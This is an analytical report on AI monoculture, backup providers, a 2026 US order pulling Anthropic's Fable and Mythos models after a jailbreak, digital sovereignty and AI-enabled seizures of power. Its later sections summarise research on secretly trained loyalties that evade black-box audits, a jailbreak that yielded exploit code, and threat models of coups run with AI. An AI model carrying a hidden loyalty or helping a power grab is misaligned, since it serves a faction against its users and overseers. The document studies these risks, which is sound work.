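A monoculture arises when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a monoculture can leave society worse off even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. The reason, as Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold restate it in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), is that a choice that looks best for each decision-maker can produce correlated failures that independent decisions would avoid.

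Suppose two firms each hire one person, in random order, from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each firm's own recruiters recognise her 70 per cent of the time, independently of each other. An algorithm on sale to both firms recognises her 85 per cent of the time, but if it misses her, it misses her for both. If both firms use recruiters, she goes unhired only when both teams fail, so someone hires her

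1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91 per cent

of the time. If both use the algorithm, someone hires her 85 per cent of the time.

The firms still have good reason to buy the algorithm. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each has a 42.5 per cent chance, down from 45.5 per cent when neither had it. Both firms do better with the algorithm, however, if it is more than 91 per cent accurate.

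### Three objections to monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan examine three objections to monoculture and think critics have overstated the problem. The best-known objection is that if every firm uses the same algorithm, every firm will reject the same person. They answer that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed whichever algorithms the firms use. If three people apply for two jobs, one of them misses out. In the example above, whenever both firms overlook the outstanding candidate, a weaker one gets the job.

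A monoculture might still exclude an entire ethnic group if its one algorithm were biased. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but point out that several different algorithms can also exclude a whole group, even if none of them ranks its members last. Which system is riskier depends on the algorithms' biases. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

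The reply about jobs is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but less so for decisions without a quota. An insurer can flag any number of claims as fraudulent, so wrongly flagging an honest customer benefits nobody else. If all insurers use the same detector, she has no other insurer to turn to.

Getting an interview is different from getting a job. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. When 20 firms each chose a language model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the difference is desirable, since good screening should reject an unqualified person everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that an extra interview is worth much to someone who still doesn't get a job.

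Another objection concerns people's control over their own prospects. A single algorithm could make it harder for applicants to improve their chances by honest effort, or make it too easy for them to learn what it rewards and game it. Hedden and Raghavan think these considerations count both for and against using one.

They find the objection about information the most persuasive. A single algorithm loses the benefit of combining different judgements, and it tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, so firms learn less about unfamiliar ones. They propose combining many algorithms into one, which could do at least as well as using them separately. They are unsure whether this is practical, and the research on correlated errors adds to the doubt. The combined algorithm would also be a new point of control, because whoever ran it could change every firm's decisions at once.

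### A shared favourite in the freight market

Markets can sometimes undo a common bias. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated 50 companies whose AI agents chose among 20 road hauliers every day for 30 days. The agents used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the first day, the same haulier was the most common first choice of every developer's model and attracted up to 76 per cent of requests.

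The agents' favourite haulier could not carry all the loads they offered it, so the simulated market offered the rejected loads to their next choices, and the favourite raised its prices. Some agents then tried cheap hauliers with no customer ratings, which let these newcomers build a reputation. The initial favourite therefore did not necessarily keep its position, although how concentrated the market ended up varied widely between simulated markets.

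When Ezaki and colleagues let agents see how much capacity each haulier had left that day, concentration fell by a third and the shippers' gains from trade doubled. Using a mixture of the three developers' models had no clearly detectable effect. Concentration rose steeply for two of the three developers' models once each agent could see more than about ten hauliers, so the platform's choice of how many to display also mattered.

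The simulation leaves out some things that matter in real freight, such as how a haulier's quality affects deliveries. Its correction also depends on popular hauliers running out of lorries, and many decisions lack that kind of feedback. A mistaken reading of the law, for example, does not become more expensive as more people adopt it. In medicine or insurance, somebody would have to correct mistakes by checking outcomes and hearing appeals.

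### What makes redundancy real?

A useful backup has to survive whatever stopped the main system. The insurer should ask both providers which sites, clouds, networks and login services they use. Two providers may rely on the same hyperscaler, because a few hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power. After the September outages, Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that customers cannot assess their risk when providers don't explain the cause of a failure. Some providers will refuse to say where they run a model, and a small customer has little power to insist, which is one argument for having public authorities supervise critical suppliers. Using two clouds also means paying to keep copies of data in both, and gives attackers two systems to target.

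Separate sites protect against outages but not against shared mistakes, which call for models with different training histories. Suppose the insurer has two frontier models decide whether to pay each claim, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on

0.05² + 0.42 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.2 per cent

of claims, or 22 in every 1,000. Replacing one of them with an open-weight model that is wrong twice as often, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the other's, cuts this to about 10. The drawback is extra work. The two models would disagree on about 130 claims in every 1,000 instead of 55, and somebody would have to check them.

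When two models disagree, it is often more useful to treat the disagreement as an alarm than to count votes. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The insurer could similarly send a claim to an employee when its models disagree. An open model distilled from the main one would probably disagree with it less often and so raise fewer alarms, and the same might be true of two models trained on the same data. Cohen and colleagues show why retraining on old data may not help. If the data contain nobody from a rare group of qualified people, every model may reject the same members of that group.

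Backup capacity has to be available during an emergency, when many other customers want it too. If several equally popular providers are running and one fails, the others can absorb all its customers only if each has spare capacity of

1 ÷ (number of providers − 1).

To cover for one equal-sized provider that fails, each of two providers would need enough spare capacity to double its output, while each of five would need an extra 25 per cent. In a chip shortage, providers have little reason to leave that much equipment idle unless customers pay them to. The insurer can save money by reserving backup capacity for only 200 of its 350 daily claims, because its staff can process the other 150 by hand. If it also ran a small model on its own machines, other companies' customers couldn't use up that capacity.

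Switching takes practice, so the insurer could send 5 per cent of its ordinary claims to the backup every day to check that the accounts, prompts and permissions still work. Those customers might get slightly worse service, and engineers would have to maintain two systems permanently. During an outage, the insurer's software should limit how often it retries. If every company's software sent all its work to the same surviving provider at once, it could overload that provider, as some people suspected had happened on 3 September.

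Not everyone should pay for all this. Cutting the share of downtime that two providers have in common from a tenth to a fiftieth would reduce the time both are down at once from 9.5 hours a year to 2.6. If an hour without AI costs the insurer $2,000, it would save about $14,000 a year, probably less than the cost of running on a second cloud. A hospital that needs AI to read urgent scans would value those seven hours much more.

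If two providers answer to the same government, one order could stop both, even if they have separate buildings, separate models and plenty of spare chips.

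## What happens when a government cuts off a model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest models and two of the most capable in the world. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone that evening. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market.

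### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer limits and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, even those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

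On 26 June a second letter let listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos again. The list included more than 100 American institutions, but the letter did not mention Fable, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports.

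### The jailbreak

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, which is a shareholder, supplier and competitor of Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. In his view, the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

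Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, frontier developers could hardly release anything. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

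If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. Officials did have some reason for caution on the first evening, because Fable had far more dangerous abilities behind its safeguards and nobody could be sure that the next jailbreak would be as narrow. But that risk doesn't explain a rule based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one.

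Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its strongest models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. The order lasted 18 days, but it led to a longer-lasting role for the government in Anthropic's releases.

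### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Companies can follow this rule for blueprints or source code because they know which employees can see them. An AI provider usually knows a customer's email address and payment details but not their citizenship, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in America.

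Business customers made it harder to sort users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's software may send requests to a model automatically, and employees of several nationalities may use that software. Anthropic would have had to know who was behind each request.

It is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but the weights never leave the provider's machines. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, which normally means handing over something like source code. The Commerce Department could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. But the same rules exempt compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct their source code.

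The department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, even though the letter applied to citizens of every country. Anthropic complied within hours anyway, so the weakness of the legal case did not help its customers.

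### What would have kept working?

Anthropic could switch Fable off wherever it ran, and the American government could order it to do so. Customers who bought Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost it too, so being able to buy the model from three other companies gave no protection.

The table shows how other arrangements would have fared.

| Arrangement | Effect of the June order | What could still stop it |
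|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from Anthropic or through a cloud company | Stopped | |
| An older Claude model | None | Another order to Anthropic |
| A rival American company's closed model | None | An order to that company |
| A European company's model on an American cloud | None | An order to the cloud company |
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | None | No order to a provider, though American rules can restrict new chips |

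The shutdown was only a mild test of dependence because the models were three days old and most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. The exceptions were companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether theirs did. Losing every Claude model at once would have been far worse, and losing every American model would have left many institutions with only the models they could run themselves.

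Chavez distinguishes the "kill switch", the power to cut customers off, from the "long arm", the power to make an American company hand over data it holds abroad. European governments worry about both, but the two require different defences. A customer that holds its own encryption keys can still be cut off, but the provider can hand over only encrypted files, at least while the data is in storage.

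Sanctions can cut off a single person or organisation. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email. American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" services with European staff and oversight. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if an order forces it to stop providing service. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

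### What allies did

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Delegates discussed exempting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron made what he called a forceful plea for America not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American AI firms could lose value if they switched access off. The leaders agreed on data sharing and common standards for testing models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026).

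In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American initiative for an allied AI supply chain. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration. His main request was for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he didn't get it.

In June the European Commission also presented a technology sovereignty package, meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require a supply chain free of non-EU interference. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU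 Trade Negotiations* interprets the policy as an attempt to gain redundancy and bargaining power, since Europe has no chipmaker comparable to Nvidia.

Chavez objects that a European-owned service may still run on American chips, software and models. This is a good reason not to expect ownership rules to bring full independence. But a European host running open weights would have been unaffected in June, so European ownership combined with an open-weight model protects against some orders.

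Britain's Sovereign AI Fund, which predates the shutdown, has up to £500 million for British AI. Bitter says G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards technological independence, although his examples extend beyond AI to PROQCIMA, a French quantum-computing programme.

Many European companies still choose American suppliers. DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, trained its own models on European computers but has made a cloud agreement with Amazon. In *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, a debate hosted by Jahangir (2026), Frederike Kaltheuner called this a "brutal business decision", because Amazon offered the best way to serve customers around the world. Lovable expanded its use of Google's cloud for similar reasons.

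### American controls since June

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed but said it would have preferred a different kind of release. The administration lifted the limits in early July after the Commerce Department tested the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Although the government had only made a request, customers without approval had to wait, as they would have under an order.

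In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it dropped a control on model weights that the department had not been enforcing. It also requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

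12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

The rule can also affect chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company, its operator must get American permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A state that buys American chips therefore uses them under conditions that Washington can change, though the rule provides no way to switch them off remotely.

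American promises can be short-lived too. In spring 2026 officials called their assurance of chip supplies to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad". In July the Commerce Department moved the country into a more trusted export group. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) criticised that decision. The November rule then added a licence requirement for chips going to the UAE, with an exception for approved entities. Washington decides which entities are approved, though those entities may notice little difference.

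Reiners writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit. This leaves out the return of Fable and the release of GPT-5.6. The claim would be fairer if it were about controls on chips.

### Was it a kill switch?

Much of Europe saw the June order as proof that a hypothetical danger was real. Politico described it as a "wake-up call", according to Semafor, and European leaders urged the continent to develop its own frontier models.

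Reiners thinks these fears are overblown. He says the administration was responding hurriedly to a jailbreak and had no tool available except export controls. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without shutting off services from its most profitable companies. The facts mostly support him. The order affected American customers as much as foreign ones, came with no demands on any ally and lasted less than three weeks.

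Some people suspected that the government instead wanted to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. The later request to OpenAI weakens this explanation, because it suggests that officials were worried about more than one company's models.

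The motive affects how likely another cut-off is, but an accidental cut-off stops a hospital's work as surely as a hostile one. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of losing its American models for 30 days at 2 per cent a year. Its average loss is

0.02 × 30 × 24 = 14.4 hours a year,

which is more than the 9.5 hours for which the insurer with two partly independent providers had no AI. The average also hides how the loss would arrive. In most years nothing would happen, and in one the hospital would have to manage for a month.

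Kaltheuner and Saari think the focus on cut-offs misses a larger problem. They argue that Europe's AI market is so entangled with American companies that increasing both supply and demand will not make it independent. If the EU subsidises AI start-ups that rent American models, or trains models that then run on American clouds, its dependence grows along with its industry. On this view, a national model is of limited use if the companies that adopt it still need Amazon to reach their customers. The argument is convincing about where the money goes, but less convincing about emergencies, when even an unprofitable national model could keep a ministry working.

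Maximilian Negele, a co-author of the scenario *Europe 2031*, argued in the same debate as Kaltheuner that Europe should have far more computing on its own soil, even if American companies own it. Europe could then threaten to shut the data centres down if Washington restricted access to models. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe host 15 per cent of the world's computing by 2031. Kaltheuner replied that reaching that share would require as much additional electricity as Germany used in 2024. She also doubted that bargaining power would restrain an administration that had already made decisions against its own economic interests. If Reiners is right about June, Kaltheuner's doubt is well founded, because a counter-threat can deter deliberate pressure but not a hasty security measure.

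Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs and architect of Pax Silica, makes the State Department's case against digital sovereignty in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and model in a market too small to support them. They would spend billions reproducing last year's technology while American firms invented the next. He points out that the United States had no national maker of 5G network equipment, so it bought from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and services that run over the network.

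Helberg is right that forty small copies would be wasteful. The 5G comparison is less reassuring, because the United States has many ways to respond if an ally withholds equipment, while most countries have few ways to respond to the United States. Reiners also notes that Helberg does not address why Europe wants sovereignty. A state that fears a cut-off needs a working substitute, even if it is not the best or most profitable model.

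### What can a middle-sized state afford?

No middle-sized state can supply all its own AI. Even the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips. Most states also cannot afford to train a leading model. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Britain's £500 million fund is a little over 1 per cent of that.

Running a model is much cheaper. Renting eight of Nvidia's B200 chips costs about $50 an hour, so 64 of them, roughly what Mozilla suggests for serving Kimi K3, would cost

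8 × $50 × 8,760 = $3.5 million a year.

Renting a hundred such clusters would cost about $350 million a year. The state would do better to buy the machines, since a provider can end a lease, though it would then also need buildings, power and staff. The rental figure is only a rough guide, but a country of moderate size could afford enough computing to keep its hospitals, tax office and emergency services supplied with AI.

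| Option | Likely cost | What remains after an American cut-off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full self-supply | Beyond almost any state | Everything | Needs a chip industry that no country has alone |
| State-owned computing with stored open weights | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Essential services | The models become outdated |
| A model trained by an alliance | Billions a year, shared | A model that members can keep improving | Members have to agree |
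| Trusted-partner access to American models | Ordinary fees | Whatever the agreement protects | Washington can withdraw it |

Weights cost almost nothing to store, but using them requires machines to run them and people who have tested them. They also become outdated, and a state may not be able to replace them. Negele said in July that China had begun restricting access to some of its open models.

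An alliance could solve the problem of ageing models. If staying some months behind the frontier cost $5 billion a year, ten countries could do it for $500 million each. Each country would need its own full copy of the weights. The members would still need chips from outside, and would have to agree on whose companies got the contracts and whose languages to prioritize. The EU and Canada are already looking for ways to combine their bargaining power, according to Reiners.

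Trusted-partner access is the cheapest option and provides the best models. Chavez wants Washington to adopt binding rules that let it cut off an ally only for specific reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. Except in emergencies, Washington would give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential public services would keep running. He concedes that an executive order would be a weak guarantee, because the next president could revoke it while the power to cut off access remained in permanent law, so he wants Congress to write the limits into statute.

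A commitment built into the technology is harder to reverse. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal on purpose. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that ability. The equivalent for AI would be to let an ally hold a copy of the weights in its own secure data centre. The US government would probably refuse this for a model like Mythos, since each extra copy would give spies another chance to steal the weights, but it might accept it for an older model that was good enough for public services.

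For most middle-sized states, the sensible choice is probably to own enough computing for essential services, keep tested open models on it, and buy American models for everything else. Any remaining money would achieve more in an alliance than in a national frontier model. The Oxford Internet Institute suggests finding the gaps inexpensively by requiring publicly funded teams to show how their systems would work if they lost a key foreign model, chip supply or source of computing.

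### A government that fears its supplier

The American government has also been a worried customer. The Pentagon wanted the right to use any AI model it bought "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which required the armed forces to stop using Claude and barred defence contractors from using it in government contracts.

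The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. It also reports that in August a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That designation was made under a different law, so the government can lose on one and keep the other. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

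The security argument has some force, because a supplier that can alter or withhold a model has some control over every operation that relies on it. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet without an order from Washington. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly during contract negotiations, and the Pentagon could have bought from another supplier. The Pentagon also restricted contractors, which put pressure on Anthropic's other customers and looks more like a punishment than a precaution.

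An army has other ways to rule out a supplier's veto. It can run a model on its own isolated machines and test each update before installing it, which prevents the supplier from changing or stopping the model during an operation. It can also keep an open-weight model or a second supplier in reserve. None of these measures forces a supplier to train a model for uses it objects to, so the army would still have to find a willing one.

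If Anthropic's influence over Claude is a risk to the Pentagon, as the Pentagon argues, it is also a risk to any allied defence ministry that uses Claude. That ministry also has to worry about orders Washington might give Anthropic.

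## Does dispersing AI make a seizure of power less likely?

If an army runs its own copy of an AI model, the supplier can't endanger the country's defence by shutting the model off. But the supplier also can't use a shutdown to obstruct an illegal order, such as a president's order to arrest the opposition. Spreading copies of a model more widely therefore protects the public in some situations and endangers it in others.

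### Seizing power with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) ask in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers, police officers and officials have to carry out the orders, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn the public. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to keep quiet, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

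0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.004 per cent.

If AI did most of the work and the plotters needed only 50 people, the chance would be 61 per cent. In practice, officers' choices are not independent, because officers watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people is easier to hide.

This danger is greatest when one person or office can instruct every system at once. A single commander could use ten thousand drones without asking anybody if they all obeyed one set of credentials, even if each drone carried its own model. A coup would be harder if the army, the police and the tax office ran separate systems, and if several officials had to approve any major change to their instructions. Keeping people in the jobs where refusing an order matters most would also help. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems themselves to follow the law and refuse to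 help with a coup, whoever gives the order.

### Hidden loyalties and visible edits

A model with a hidden loyalty advances the interests of one person or organisation but otherwise behaves normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, showed that developers can train such loyalties into small models, that testing from outside mostly misses them, and that checking the training data can catch them.

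A hidden loyalty does the most damage when many institutions use the same model and only a few of the developer's employees can see how it was trained. Buying from several developers limits how far one loyalty can spread, and giving outside inspectors access to the training data makes a loyalty harder to hide. Open weights offer only partial protection. Nobody can remotely add a loyalty to a downloaded copy, but any loyalty already in the model remains, and developers of open models seldom publish enough training data for outsiders to check for one.

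Changing a model's instructions is much easier than retraining it. Every request to a chatbot comes with a system prompt, standing instructions that the provider writes and users normally don't see. In February 2025 users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that its prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. In July Grok praised Hitler after another update, which xAI said had been live for 16 hours.

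Each of these changes took effect for users everywhere at once. People noticed because the results were crude and public, but a slight bias in how a chatbot describes politicians might go unnoticed for months. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, which helps outsiders spot changes as long as the published prompt is the one in use. An organisation running its own copy of a model would not receive such an edit.

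### Exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Laboratories normally use a new model internally before releasing it, and the largest ones have enough chips to run many copies. Suppose a laboratory uses a model for three months before release, its nearest rival is two months behind, and open-weight models take six months to match a released one. The laboratory then leads its rival by two months and everyone who relies on open weights by nine. Having close rivals and letting outsiders use the model early both shorten the period of exclusive access.

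Anthropic had such a lead in cryptography in November 2026. Its unreleased Claude models had found new results on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers, and the company published them in four papers on 30 November. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, one paper describes a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematics behind two American standards faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains.

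The discovery therefore gave Anthropic no practical power over anyone, but Anthropic controlled who learned of it and when. The company showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the American government, while everyone else had only rumours. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the speculation after an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of a new group of cryptographers.

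A more serious case became public days later, on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They say the public faces no immediate threat. Still, two companies and one government knew for a time about flaws in systems that people worldwide rely on. They used that time to prepare a warning, but a group seeking power would have had good reason to keep the weaknesses secret.

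Rivalry between the two laboratories offered some protection, because both found weaknesses and neither could count on being the only one that knew. But both reported to the same government, so their rivalry did little to protect other countries. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* raises the question of whether informal contact with governments is adequate oversight when a few private actors hold technology this powerful. Such contact isn't enough if the government itself wants to misuse the technology.

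### Losing power without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. Citizens influence states and markets by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because states and companies need them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over this work, companies and governments have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content.

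*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that depend on oil or minerals for revenue neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them. A state that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same. In rich countries, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine would treat a large rise in that share as a warning sign.

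Their own examples show that incentives do not determine the outcome. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while Equatorial Guinea cut infant deaths only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on what the rulers see as threats to their survival. This is worrying because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest, and a ruler with little to fear from the public would have less reason to follow Oman's example.

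The evidence for the slower route is mostly reasoning from incentives and history. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long chip shortage or a political backlash could stop the process partway. But the early steps do not require superhuman AI. As Chin and colleagues note, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and one group can lose control while another keeps it.

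### Would many owners prevent it?

Competition between owners helps drive gradual disempowerment. Suppose ten companies each pay people to review their AI's decisions, which adds 10 per cent to their costs. If one stops, it can undercut the others, and they have to follow or lose customers. A monopolist could afford to keep the reviewers, although nothing would force it to. Kulveit and colleagues describe similar pressure on states, which may hand more decisions to AI for fear of falling behind rivals. Having ten suppliers instead of one makes customers less dependent on any single supplier, but it doesn't give workers bargaining power if none of the suppliers needs their labour.

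Spreading ownership among citizens is more promising than spreading it among companies. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes ordinary people more productive, and later AI that acts for each individual user. They also discuss Norway, whose oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. A 3 per cent return on that would be

0.03 × $300,000 = $9,000 a year

for each person. A single public body holds this wealth, so Norway avoided the resource curse with highly concentrated ownership. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage.

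Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government needs its citizens' cooperation while it depends on their taxes, and would gain leverage over them if they came to depend on such payments. A public fund could therefore replace lost wages without replacing the influence that came with them.

### The case against dispersal

Dispersing powerful AI also gives it to careless and malicious people. If one person is enough to cause harm, the good intentions of most other owners won't prevent it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in June 2026, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. If someone discovers a dangerous use a year after release, people can still use every existing copy that way, and owners can remove a model's tendency to refuse.

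The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom asked what would have happened if it had been physically possible to make them at home. Somebody among millions would probably have used one, and no ordinary police force could have stopped everyone who might try.

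Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" proposes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its present condition, in which governments can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. Bostrom uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If AI helps someone discover one, wide access to AI would make the result much worse. If fewer people had access, governments would have time to find a defence, and a central provider could at least block requests it recognised as dangerous.

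One of Bostrom's possible remedies is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI watches for suspicious behaviour. Drago and Laine attack this as Orwellian. Bostrom chose the Orwellian language as a reminder of how people could abuse such a system, and he did not claim to know that the hypothesis was true. But the objection is serious, because whoever controlled the panopticon would find it much easier to stay in power. We also can't use Bostrom's argument to determine whether a particular AI model is dangerous enough to justify restricting it.

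Competition can also make laboratories less cautious. A laboratory that spends three more months testing a model bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to its rivals, while the public gets most of the benefit. The more laboratories there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that one will skip the tests, which puts pressure on the others to do the same.

### How experts rate the dangers

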